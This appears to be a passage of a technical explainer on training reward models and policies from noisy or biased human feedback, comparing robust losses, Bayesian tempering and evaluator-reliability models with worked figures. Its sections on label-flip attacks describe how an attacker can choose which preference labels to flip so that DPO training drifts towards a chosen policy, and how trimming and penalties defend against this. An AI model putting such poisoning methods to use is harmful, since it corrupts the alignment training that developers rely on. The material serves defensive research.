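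Median-of-means lies between the two. The learner divides its values into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. With nine groups, altering four values changes at most four averages, so the median stays within the range of the other five. Altering five values in five different groups can move the median outside the range of the unaltered averages.

Smaller groups raise the breakdown point, but they can make the median uninformative when the learner rarely tries an option. Suppose an EXP3 learner tries a headline in 5% of rounds. It records 0 in the other rounds and divides each rating it receives by 0.05, which gives values of up to 20. If it splits 900 rounds into nine groups of 100, the breakdown point is 5/900, or about 0.6%. Ninety groups of ten would raise it to 5%, but about 60% of those groups would contain only zeros, so the median would almost always be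 0 even for an excellent headline. Neither group size corrects a bias that every rating shares.

When a model with fixed features learns from comparisons, a label's influence is roughly the slope of the loss with respect to the difference between the two answers' scores, multiplied by the difference between their features. A developer can therefore limit the slope, or limit the effect of pairs whose features differ greatly.

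### Limiting the push

A bounded loss has a ceiling, so a single label can add only so much to the total however strongly the model disagrees with it. The likelihood correction is an example. A loss is symmetric if its values for a verdict and for the opposite verdict always add up to the same constant. The simplest symmetric loss is 1 − p, the probability of the opposite verdict. If flips reverse labels with probability ε, its average becomes

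(1 − ε)(1 − p) + εp = (1 − 2ε)(1 − p) + ε.

For any ε below one half, the model that minimises this average also minimises the average on clean labels, so the developer doesn't need to know ε. But the loss doesn't measure the strength of a preference, because on a single pair it is lowest when the model gives the majority's choice a probability of 1, whether the true probability is 0.51 or 0.90. A label's push on the model is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that label, so the push is 0.09 whether p is 0.9 or 0.1. Labels that the model gives a low probability therefore have little effect, which protects a good model from wrong labels but also limits how much correct labels can improve a bad one.

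Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give every comparison its own outlier term. Their method, R3M, models the probability of the recorded verdict as σ(d + δ), where δ is an error specific to that label, and adds a cost of λ|δ| to the loss. For a given gap d, the best value is

δ = max(0, log(1/λ − 1) − d).

Let p be the probability that the model gives the verdict without δ. If p is at least 1 − λ, δ is zero and the push on the scores is the usual 1 − p. Otherwise δ rises until the probability of the verdict reaches 1 − λ, which makes the push λ. The push is therefore the smaller of 1 − p and λ. With λ = 0.3, a label that the model gave a probability of 0.1 pushes by 0.3 instead of 0.9.

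When evaluators honestly disagree, the cap makes the model's probabilities too extreme, because it weakens the minority's labels more than the majority's. If 60% of evaluators prefer A and the pair has many labels, the model settles on a probability of 0.80 for A instead of 0.60. At 0.80, each label for A pushes with strength 0.2 and each label for B pushes with the capped strength of 0.3, so the two sides balance (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4 × 0.3).

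Bukharin and colleagues prove that the error in the scores approaches zero as the dataset grows, if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. A constant flip rate doesn't meet this condition. The theorem also sets the penalty on outliers so high that every δ is zero, which makes R3M identical to the standard fit. It therefore shows that a small number of wrong labels does little harm to an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The evidence that outlier terms help comes from experiments.

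In three simulated robot tasks, the researchers generated labels from a known reward function and corrupted them in three ways, each at three levels of severity. They measured performance as a share of what reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward, over ten runs per setting. R3M did better than the standard loss in 26 of the 27 settings, although the runs varied widely. In the Hopper task, when labels for closely matched pairs were noisiest, R3M scored 0.65 and the standard loss scored 0.36. When the researchers reversed the labels for the clearest quarter of the pairs, both methods largely failed, scoring 0.26 or less in all three tasks.

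They also applied R3M to DPO with Llama-2 7B, using existing human labels. Claude 3 Sonnet judged the resulting answers to 800 prompts against the starting model's.

| Method | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| DPO with R3M | 64.1% | 62.1% |
| DPO after filtering out doubtful pairs | 55.1% | 62.6% |
| KTO | 35.8% | 39.3% |

KTO, another loss that gives less weight to labels the model can't predict, did worst on both tasks. R3M assigned a nonzero outlier term to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. Claude agreed with these labels less often than with the rest, which suggests many were wrong.

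### Removing the pairs that could do the most damage

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, instead limit the effect of a pair's features. They consider policies that are linear in fixed features, as in the error bound above. A correct label pushes the policy towards the better answer by 1 − p, and a flipped label pushes it the other way by p. Counting direction, the two pushes always differ by 1, so a flip changes the training gradient by τ times the difference between the two answers' features, whatever the policy has learned so far. The size of that change is the pair's impact. A developer can compute it before training, and it doesn't depend on which answer is labelled the winner.

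Trim-K discards the K pairs with the highest impact, where K is the largest number of flipped labels the developer wants to guard against. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight. Neither version is designed to identify the false labels. Let N be the number of pairs, S the sum of the K highest impacts and s the highest impact among the remaining pairs. After trimming, flipping K labels can change the average gradient by at most Ks/(N − K). But discarding clean pairs also changes the average gradient, by up to (S + Ks)/N.

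Without any defence, K flips could change the average gradient by at most S/N, which is less than this second amount alone. The worst-case guarantee is therefore no reason to prefer trimming to plain DPO. Trimming helps only when it removes the flipped pairs and the clean pairs it discards resemble those it keeps.

Yang and colleagues tested this on 160,000 pairs of Reddit answers, with features from a small fixed text encoder, and flipped 30% of the labels in one of three ways. They flipped labels at random, flipped the pairs with the highest impact, or chose flips that together drew training towards a policy on the opposite side of the starting point from the one learned from clean labels. The table gives the KL divergence from the policy that plain DPO learned from clean labels, so lower is better. The penalty in the last two rows keeps the parameters close to their starting values.

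| Method | Random flips | Highest-impact pairs flipped | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Unbiased loss with ε = 0.3 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| DR-DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft trimming | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Plain DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

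The unbiased loss was the best method against random flips but the worst against the targeted attack. At ε = 0.3 it adds 0.75 to the push of every label, and the extra pushes from false labels cancel only if the flips are spread evenly. DR-DPO weights each label by p, its probability under the current model, so the label's push is proportional to p(1 − p), as in the symmetric loss. Once the model begins to fit the attacker's labels, it gives the honest labels a lower probability, so they lose weight.

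Trimming worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that trimming discards. In the targeted attack, it discarded only 42% of the flipped pairs, along with nearly 28,000 clean ones, and about a quarter of the remaining labels were still false. The penalty gave most of the protection in that attack, because it limits what the policy learns from any label, true or false. On clean data, the penalty alone moved the policy by 0.069, compared with 0.018 for trimming 30% of the pairs and 0.007 for soft trimming.

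Against smaller attacks, these defences can do worse than plain DPO. In a second experiment with 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets, a targeted attacker flipped between 5% and 30% of the labels. At 5%, every method with the penalty ended up further from the clean policy than plain DPO did. On the Reddit data, the distance was 0.030 with the penalty and 0.015 for plain DPO. At 30%, the distance was 0.039 for trimming with the penalty and 0.110 for plain DPO.

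### A slant is not a flip rate

A single flip rate can fail badly when errors depend on content. Xu and colleagues simulated such errors by computing a flip probability for each pair from features such as the answers' length, then reversing the labels of all pairs above a threshold. With 40% of labels reversed in UltraFeedback, a small model trained with the unbiased loss ranked only 47.7% of clean test pairs correctly, below both chance and plain DPO's 51.9%. Their method, which uses the likelihood correction but estimates a separate ε for each pair from the answers' lengths, reached 70.8%. When the estimated ε exceeds one half, the loss trains the model to prefer the answer that the label marked as worse.

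The test favoured the method because a formula of the same kind had produced the flipped labels. The method's features are also the same whichever answer won. They include the answers' average length and the size of the difference in length, but not which answer is longer. The method can therefore learn that evaluators make more mistakes on long answers, but not that they prefer long answers.

No flip rate can describe such a preference. If evaluators favour length by 0.8 log-odds, as in the earlier example, a better answer that should win 60% of the time wins about 40% of the time when it is the shorter one and 77% when it is the longer one. The first figure corresponds to a flip rate of 0.99. The second would require a rate of −0.85, which is impossible because flips never move a probability further from one half.

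Correcting for flips then increases the error. In the first pair, about 60% of the recorded labels favour the wrong answer. The unbiased loss and the likelihood correction with ε = 0.2 both raise the estimated preference for that answer to 66%. R3M with λ = 0.3 raises it to 80%, because it treats the honest minority's labels as outliers. Trimming leaves the same bias in the pairs it keeps.

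## What does a Bayesian learner believe when its model of the evaluator is wrong?

Correcting for randomly flipped labels worsens a bias towards length, because the correction assumes the wrong kind of error. Every update a Bayesian learner makes also depends on an assumption about the evaluator's errors. To apply Bayes' rule to a label, the learner needs a model of the evaluator that gives the probability of each possible label under each hypothesis.

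### Counting approvals

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, study a learner that plays a simple video game while a person labels some of its actions "right" or "wrong". They assume that the person knows the right action and that each label is correct with probability q, the evaluator's accuracy. An approval then multiplies the odds that the action is right by q/(1 − q), and a disapproval divides them by the same amount. If Δ now stands for approvals minus disapprovals, a learner that starts from even odds gives the action a probability of

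q^Δ / (q^Δ + (1 − q)^Δ)

of being right. With q = 0.8 and Δ = 3, this is 64/65, or 0.985.

When exactly one of several actions is right, approvals of one action also count against the others. At q = 0.8, each action's probability is proportional to 4^Δ, so net approvals of 3, 1 and 0 give the first action a probability of 64/69, or 0.93. The learner multiplies these probabilities by those it derived from its own score in the game, then rescales them. If there are two actions and the learner's own experience gives the first a probability of 0.2, three net approvals of that action raise its combined probability to 0.94.

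Griffith and colleagues tested the rule on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated person labeling its actions. When labels were correct only 55% of the time but followed every action, the rule did about as well as learning without feedback in both games. In Pac-Man, three methods that convert labels into rewards did worse than learning without feedback, but the researchers had tuned those methods for perfect labels.

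Griffith and colleagues then gave the learner a wrong value of q. The evaluator's true accuracy was 0.8, and it labeled half of the actions. With q set to 0.55, the feedback was almost useless. With q set to 1.0, the learner improved faster than with the correct value, even though the formula then treats a single net approval as proof. The simulated errors were independent, so correct labels soon outnumbered wrong ones, and the game's score provided a second check. They warn that overestimating q can lead to a bad policy when labels are rare.

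### A million to one for the wrong action

The rule fails when the evaluator tends to approve a wrong action. If the approval rate for that action is 55%, 100 labels contain 55 approvals and 45 disapprovals on average, so Δ is 10. At q = 0.8, the learner puts the odds that the action is right at 4^10, about a million to one. Its own experience would have to favour the other action by more than that to outweigh the labels.

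The labels themselves are evidence that the model is wrong. If the action were right and q were 0.8, the chance of 55 or fewer approvals in 100 would be about one in 70 million. But the record would be even less likely if the action were wrong and drew approval only 20% of the time. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, so the posterior doesn't show that both fit badly.

A better model of the evaluator reverses the conclusion. Suppose the learner knows this evaluator approves right actions 80% of the time and wrong ones 55% of the time. An approval then multiplies the odds that the action is right by 0.8/0.55, or 1.45, and a disapproval multiplies them by 0.2/0.45, or 0.44. The same 55 approvals and 45 disapprovals now give odds of about 8 million to one that the action is wrong.

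### Where the beliefs end up

Under suitable conditions, a misspecified posterior concentrates near the hypotheses that come closest to predicting the data, among those the prior allows. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) prove this in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, measuring closeness by KL divergence from the true distribution. A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model therefore ends up at the same nearest fit as the ordinary version.

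In the approval example, the true rate is 0.55 and the two hypotheses predict 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.159 for the first and 0.297 for the second. On average, each label raises the log-odds of the wrong conclusion by the difference, 0.139, which multiplies the odds by about a million over 100 labels. Any approval rate above one half leads to the same conclusion.

At exactly one half, the two hypotheses are equally close and the beliefs never settle. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that a misspecified posterior can become confined to a set of hypotheses without converging to any distribution over them. Here Δ wanders at random, and after 10,000 labels it is typically about 100 above or below zero. The learner then holds odds of around 10^60 to one, but enough further labels will reverse them.

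A learner can also settle on the right value but be wrong about its uncertainty. According to *Variational bagging* (2025), a misspecified posterior's intervals don't generally contain the best-fitting value as often as they should. Suppose 25 people independently approve or disapprove, and three others copy each person's rating, for a total of 100 ratings. If the approval rate is near one half and the learner treats all 100 ratings as independent, its posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.05, but the estimate's actual standard deviation is about 0.10. Its 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 67% of the time.

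### Raising the likelihood to a power

Tempered updating weakens every piece of evidence by the same proportion:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^w,

where w is usually between 0 and 1. Standard Bayesian updating has w = 1, and at w = 0 the learner never moves from its prior. With w = 1/3, three approvals count as one, so the probability in the first example is 0.8 instead of 0.985. The formula has the same form as the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with the prior in place of the starting policy and w in place of 1/τ.

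If the learner's only mistake is counting the same evidence several times, tempering can correct it exactly. Suppose three people each give one independent approval, and each approval is copied three times, making twelve in total. The odds should be 4^3, or 64 to 1. Ordinary updating gives 4^12, about 17 million to 1, and tempering with w = 1/4 brings the odds back to 64 to 1.

Tempering doesn't change which hypothesis the evidence favours. With w = 1/3, 100 labels from the evaluator who approves a wrong action 55% of the time produce odds of about 100 to 1 in favour of the mistaken hypothesis, instead of a million to one. After 300 labels, the odds still reach a million to one. For any fixed w above zero, the learner needs 1/w times as many labels to become equally sure of the same mistake.

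In *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove that once there is enough data for the posterior to concentrate, every w within a fixed range gives nearly the same predictions, whether or not the model is correct. If 5,500 of 10,000 ratings are approvals and the learner started with a uniform prior over approval rates, it predicts approval with probability about 0.55 at both w = 1 and w = 1/3. They also found that w can still matter in small samples. A learner with only a few ratings, all approvals, is better off keeping some of its prior doubt.

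### Choosing the exponent

Tempering is most useful when a wrong model keeps the posterior from concentrating on the model's best hypothesis. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives an example in which the learner fits a curve to data whose true curve is a flat line. About half the data points lie exactly on the line at one location, and the rest scatter around it. The learner's models include the flat line, but they all assume equal scatter everywhere. As data accumulated, standard Bayesian updating put most of its probability on increasingly complicated curves that predicted badly.

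A learner that assumes one noise level for every item makes a similar mistake when some items are so easy that evaluators always agree. Grünwald and van Ommen don't claim the full failure is common in real data, and they say that question needs further study.

Their remedy, SafeBayes, tries a series of exponents, such as 1, 1/2 and 1/4. For each exponent it goes through the data in order and does the following:

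1. It computes the tempered posterior from the observations so far.
2. It works out the log loss (minus the log of the predicted probability) that each hypothesis would incur on the next observation.
3. It averages those losses using the posterior probabilities and adds the result to a running total.

It then chooses the exponent with the lowest total. In the example with 100 data points, that was about 0.4, and the fitted curve was close to the flat line.

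In the third step, SafeBayes computes each hypothesis's loss and then averages the losses, so it penalises a posterior that spreads over many bad hypotheses. The usual Bayesian score averages the hypotheses' predictions before computing the loss, which lets several bad hypotheses offset one another's errors. It tends to select an exponent near 1. The two scores are nearly equal when the posterior is concentrated.

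Newer methods use held-out data. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, split the data in two and compute a tempered posterior from the first part for each candidate w. They then use the second part to form a posterior over w. They score the held-out observations jointly when the goal is to estimate the model's parameters, and one at a time when the goal is prediction. On simulated test data, the resulting posteriors outperformed standard Bayesian inference.

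The method used to choose the exponent w can determine whether the learner keeps learning. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, simulated regressions with an important variable missing and up to 5,000 observations. With SafeBayes and ordinary leave-one-out cross-validation, w approached a constant. With a Bayesian form of cross-validation, w fell roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of observations. If w is 10/n, the data carry the weight of ten observations however many the learner collects. Some methods occasionally produced an infinite exponent, which puts all the probability on the single best-fitting value. Ray and colleagues prove that w must shrink more slowly than 1/√n for the posterior mean to stay as accurate as the ordinary maximum-likelihood estimate in large samples.

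None of these methods can detect a consistent bias, because they score predictions of more data from the same source. In the approval example, the evaluator is wrong about the action but fairly predictable. The false hypothesis that the action is right has an average log loss of 0.847 per label, compared with 0.986 for the true hypothesis that it is wrong. A larger w moves the learner towards the false hypothesis sooner, so among exponents up to 1 the expected SafeBayes loss is lowest at w = 1.

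### Acting on a posterior

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, turns a posterior into a bandit algorithm. In each round the learner draws one value for every arm from its current beliefs and chooses the arm with the highest value. It therefore chooses each arm with the probability it assigns to that arm being the best. The learner in Griffith and colleagues' games draws values in the same way, but it does so many times and counts how often each action has the highest value.

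Suppose readers have approved headline A 8 times out of 10 and headline B 5 times out of 10. With a uniform prior over each approval rate, a random draw from B's posterior exceeds one from A's about 9% of the time, so the learner shows B that often. As ratings accumulate, the posteriors narrow and the learner shows the weaker headline less and less. If the ratings are honest, regret grows only with log T, where T is the number of rounds, as it does for UCB.

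A few false ratings can nearly end this exploration. Suppose the learner knows that B's approval rate is 0.5. A's true rate is 0.6, but an attacker turns every rating of A into a disapproval. After n disapprovals, the chance that A's draw exceeds 0.5 is 0.5^(n+1). After 12 disapprovals it is 1 in 8,192, so over 10,000 rounds the learner tries A only about a dozen times and has a regret of nearly 1,000. It took 148 false ratings to mislead the elimination rule in the earlier headline example.

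Tempering helps considerably if the attack is brief. With w = 1/3, 12 disapprovals count as four, and the chance of trying A again is 1 in 32 per round. If the attacker has stopped by then, honest ratings soon arrive and A's estimate recovers. When all ratings are honest, tempering leads to about three times as much exploration in the long run. If a permanent slant reverses the order of two headlines, tempering only delays the mistake, and Thompson sampling settles on the worse headline at any fixed w above zero.

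### Which errors can a model of human choice tolerate?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, which requires a model of how the two are related. The most common model is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ). Q is the action's long-run value, and β, the rationality parameter, measures how reliably the person picks better actions. For a choice between two answers, Boltzmann rationality reduces to the Bradley-Terry model with every score gap multiplied by β.

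Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors three common models tolerate when data are unlimited. They use two standards. The weaker one requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
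|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | Any behaviour that includes every action and favours the best ones | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy (reward plus a bonus for randomness) | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |
| Perfect optimality | None | Fails even when the model is correct |

The Boltzmann model can be quite wrong about the person and still meet the weaker standard. If the person takes the best of three actions 50% of the time, the second best 20% and the worst 30%, the learner still identifies the best action. But it ranks the other two in the wrong order, which matters when the best action is unavailable. For comparisons, the better answer must win more than half the time. The bias towards length violates this condition in the earlier worked example, where the better answer won only 40% of the time.

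None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or wrong beliefs about what actions lead to. The discount rate measures how much less a reward is worth for each step of delay. Suppose a person multiplies a reward's value by 0.7 for each step. They take a reward of 6 now over a reward of 10 two steps later, because the later one is worth only 4.9 to them. A learner that knows the later reward is 10 but assumes a factor of 0.95 calculates that the person values it at 9.0, and wrongly concludes that the immediate reward is worth more than 9.0.

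These results require an exact match, so assuming a discount factor of 0.949 when the true one is 0.95 counts as a failure. Skalse and Abate expect nearly correct assumptions to give a nearly correct reward, but they leave that question open.

### When a small modelling error has a large effect

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure how the error in the inferred reward depends on the error in the model of the person. Their first result is that when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, the model can be almost exactly right in every situation and still lead to an inferred reward whose squared error is more than half the largest possible.

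The proof concentrates the model's error on the actions that happen to be in the data. Suppose the model gives a window of actions a total probability of one in a million, but the person is 1,000 times likelier than that to choose from it when one particular reward is the true one. The KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model is only about 0.006, but each observed action inside such a window should add 6.9 to the log-likelihood of that reward. A learner whose model lacks these windows misses this evidence and can infer a very different reward.

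Real people are unlikely to have biases at exactly the actions a dataset contains. Hong and colleagues rule such cases out by assuming that the log-probability of every action is strongly concave in the reward parameters, with a curvature of at least c. Roughly, as a parameter rises, an action that has started to become less likely can't become more likely again. The expected squared error in the reward parameters is then at most

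(2/c) × the average KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model,

where the average runs over the situations the person actually encounters. Halving the divergence halves the bound.

They also bound the divergence for two specific biases, short-sightedness and wrong beliefs about how the environment responds. In both cases the bound is proportional to the size of the bias, but it can be very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.95 and a true one of 0.9, the bound is 80.

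The experiments were more encouraging than the bounds, because small errors in the model led to only small errors in the inferred reward in three grid mazes and a game of landing a spacecraft. Hong and colleagues also collected landings from ten people, who often misjudged gravity and crashed before reaching the pad. As the team moved the assumed model from near-optimal play towards how these people played, the error in the inferred reward fell. In each experiment the learner had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad. A reward model for chatbot answers has far more parameters, and the data may leave some of them poorly determined.

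### Options the person never had

A learner can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) found that some of these mistakes do no harm on average, while others lead the learner to believe the opposite of the truth.

A learner can become confident about an answer the evaluator never saw if it wrongly thinks the answer was shown. Suppose answers A and B have scores of 0 and 1, and the learner wants to know whether a third answer, C, scores 3 or −3. The evaluator sees only A and B, but the learner thinks C was also on the screen. If C scored 3, the evaluator would probably have picked it, so the learner takes a choice of either A or B as evidence that C is bad. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, each choice multiplies the odds on −3 by 6.3. Starting from even odds, five choices raise them to about 10,000 to 1. The opposite mistake does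 much less harm in the same model. If C was on the screen and the learner doesn't know it, the choices between A and B still give the right odds between those two, and the learner misses only the information about C.

Bobu and co-authors (2020) proposed a safeguard for feedback that none of the learner's hypotheses explains. Their robot estimates β together with the reward. If a person pushes its arm in a way that makes little sense under any reward it can represent, the robot estimates a low β and learns little from the push. For example, a robot whose hypotheses concern only speed and distance shouldn't draw strong conclusions when someone corrects the angle of a cup.

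This safeguard works less well when one of the learner's hypotheses fits the bias. In the approval example, a learner that estimated q from the labels would get about 0.55 under the hypothesis that the action is right. Ten net approvals would give odds of only about 7 to 1 instead of a million to 1. But the odds would still favour the wrong conclusion, and after 1,000 labels with the same approval rate they would exceed 500 million to 1.

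### Lowering the assumed rationality of suspect comparisons

To correct the direction of its beliefs, a learner needs information about which labels are biased. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, get this information from a language model. The judge estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced a verdict. The learner then fits the Bradley-Terry model with a separate β for each comparison:

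β = σ(k × (threshold − D)).

In the larger experiment, k was 30 and the threshold was 0.4, so β was about 0.95 at D = 0.3 and about 0.05 at D = 0.5. This effectively removes most of the labels the judge suspects.

The researchers tested the method on questions designed to trigger biases, such as the gambler's fallacy or anchoring on a first number. Each question had one correct answer and one that reflected the bias. To simulate the evaluators, they labelled the biased answer as better three times as often as the correct one. After fitting the reward model, they used reinforcement learning to train Mistral-7B, a small language model, and measured how often it chose the correct answer on 2,900 new questions. Before this training, it did so 42.4% of the time.

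| Biased labels per correct label | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 didn't help either. With three biased labels for each correct one, any fixed β gives the biased answer a lead of (log 3)/β, which is 1.1 at β = 1 and 11 at β = 0.1. The correct answer can come out ahead only if β differs between the two kinds of label. For example, if the judge gives the biased labels a D of 0.5 and the correct one a D of 0.3, the best fit puts the correct answer ahead by about 2.6.

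A smaller experiment confirmed that the judge has to assess the verdict as well as the question. When β depended only on whether the question invited a bias, the trained model's accuracy was 9.4%, about the same as with β fixed at 1 (9.9%). When β depended on the answer the evaluator had chosen, accuracy was 54.6%. The experiment used only 21 questions, but the reason for the difference is clear, because scoring the question alone gives all its labels the same β.

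The judge in the larger experiment, another version of Mistral-7B, identified the more biased answer 82.2% of the time. For each type of bias, the researchers used 20 labelled examples to check whether the judge's scores pointed the wrong way, and reversed them if they did. They also chose k and the threshold using questions with known answers. They compared the method only with fixed and random values of β, so we don't know whether it works better than deleting the suspect labels.

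The gains depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. On the 21 types of bias where the judge was more than 85% accurate, the method raised the share of correct answers by more than 80 percentage points over a fixed β. On the four types where the judge was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most one point. A judge that shared the evaluators' bias would assign a higher D to the correct verdicts, so the learner would discount the labels that could have corrected it.

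## Can the learner work out which evaluators to trust?

Horter and colleagues used a language model to find suspect verdicts. A learner without such a model can still compare several people's judgments of the same answers, because the pattern of their agreements gives some evidence of how accurate each person is.

### Weighting votes when accuracy is known

Suppose the learner knows each evaluator's accuracy q, and their errors are independent. By Bayes' rule, each vote for A then adds

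log(q / (1 − q))

to the log-odds that A is correct, and each vote for B subtracts it. In this example, one evaluator votes for A and two vote for B:

| Accuracy q | Vote | Weight | Change in A's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | A | 2.20 | +2.20 |
| 0.6 | B | 0.41 | −0.41 |
| 0.3 | B | −0.85 | +0.85 |

With even prior odds, the total of 2.64 gives odds of 14 to 1 for A, so A is correct with probability 0.93 even though the majority chose B. The third evaluator is wrong more often than right, so their vote for B is evidence for A. Without that vote, A's probability would be 0.86.

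*Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) applies this weighting to the "right" and "wrong" labels that Griffith and colleagues studied. In its simulated Pac-Man games, a trainer with 0.2 accuracy helped the learner about as much as one with 0.8, as long as the learner estimated the accuracy from the labels. When the learner assumed 0.8 for every trainer, the inaccurate ones severely harmed its performance.

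### Estimating the answers and the evaluators together

If the learner knew the correct answers, it could measure each evaluator's accuracy, and if it knew the accuracies, it could work out the answers. Usually it knows neither. Two statisticians, Dawid and Skene, proposed a solution in 1979 that alternates between the two problems:

1. Guess the answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each evaluator's accuracy as the share of their votes that match the answers, counting uncertain answers in proportion to their probability.
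3. Use these accuracies to recompute the probability of each answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

This is an example of expectation-maximisation (EM). No round can make the recorded votes less likely under the model, but the procedure can stop at a solution that is only locally best.

Suppose evaluators X, Y and Z have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and judge the same 100 pairs. On average, all three agree on 44 pairs, X disagrees with the other two on 12, Y on 14 and Z on 30. If the learner first treats the majority's choice as correct, it estimates the accuracies as 0.88, 0.86 and 0.70. These estimates imply that the majority is 95% likely to be right when Z dissents but only 66% likely when X does. Re-estimating the accuracies with these probabilities gives 0.86, 0.84 and 0.63, and further rounds slowly bring them to the true values. The learner then accepts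 X's choice in the 12 pairs where X disagrees with the other two, and X is right in about seven of them.

The votes contain enough information for this because the agreement between two independent evaluators depends on both accuracies:

2 × agreement rate − 1 = (2q_X − 1)(2q_Y − 1).

Three evaluators give three such equations for three unknown accuracies. Two evaluators give only one equation for two unknowns, so their votes alone can't show which is better. Errors that all the evaluators share make the equation wrong, because they raise agreement without raising accuracy.

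Dawid and Skene's full method estimates a table of error rates for each evaluator. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply it to chatbot comparisons where the verdict can be A, B or a tie. A cautious evaluator might pick the better answer 60% of the time, call a tie 35% of the time and pick the worse answer 5% of the time. This person's vote for B multiplies the odds of B over A by 12, while a tie leaves them unchanged.

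### Careless, undiscerning or slanted?

Giving each evaluator a single accuracy implies that they are equally likely to make a mistake on every comparison, but people make more mistakes when the items are close. Several models therefore combine evaluator reliability with Bradley-Terry scores. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests the main ones. In this table, d is the score of item i minus the score of item j.

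| Model | Probability that the evaluator prefers i | What differs between evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd-BT | qσ(d) + (1 − q)σ(−d) | How often they reverse a verdict |
| Steepness | σ(βd) | How sharply they tell items apart |
| FactorBT | gσ(d) + (1 − g)σ(b·x) | How often they ignore quality and go by irrelevant features x |
| BARP | σ(d + θ(G_i − G_j)) | The advantage θ they give to members of a group, for which G = 1 |

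Crowd-BT gives each evaluator their own flip rate, 1 − q, which suits people who sometimes click the wrong button. With q = 0.8, an evaluator never picks the better item more than 80% of the time, however large the gap between the two items' scores. The steepness model suits people who know little about the subject. With a steepness of β = 0.5, an evaluator picks the better item 55% of the time when the gap is 0.4 log-odds, 88% when it is 4 and 98% when it is 8.

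*Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) introduces FactorBT, a model designed to correct for influences such as an item's position on the screen. On real crowdsourced data, it ranked items more accurately than earlier models. BARP adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, like the slant towards length in the earlier worked example. It can detect that one evaluator favours long answers more than another does, but it can't distinguish a slant that everyone shares from higher quality.

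Shejole and colleagues fit the steepness model with an EM algorithm called BoRaEM. BoRaEM first holds the scores fixed and estimates each worker's β from how often they choose the higher-scoring item. Suppose a worker has judged ten pairs, each with a score gap of 1, and chosen the higher-scoring item in seven. Starting from zero, β moves to 0.8 and then settles at log(7/3), or about 0.85. A worker who chose it five times gets a β of zero, and one who chose it three times gets about −0.85. BoRaEM then refits the scores, ignoring workers with a β of zero and reversing the verdicts of those with a negative β. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes the same effect in a related model, where annotators with a very small steepness parameter choose nearly at random and receive little weight.

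The researchers tested the models on two datasets with known answers. In one, workers judged which of two people in photographs was older, and in the other, which of two passages was harder to read. The last five rows show how often each model ordered a pair correctly.

| | Face ages | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 9,150 | 472 |
| Workers | 4,091 | 624 |
| Comparisons | 250,249 | 11,763 |
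| Bradley-Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| BARP | 79.08% | 68.19% |
| FactorBT | 79.16% | 69.47% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |

Estimating reliability gained only 0.2 percentage points on the photographs. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed test questions with large age gaps, so there was little left to correct. Shejole and colleagues then added simulated spammers until spammers made up 44% of the workers. Some chose at random, some always picked the same side, and others reversed the correct answer. The steepness models were the most robust, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT, while plain Bradley-Terry and BARP became much less accurate. BARP has no parameter for carelessness, so it can't give less weight to workers who click at random.

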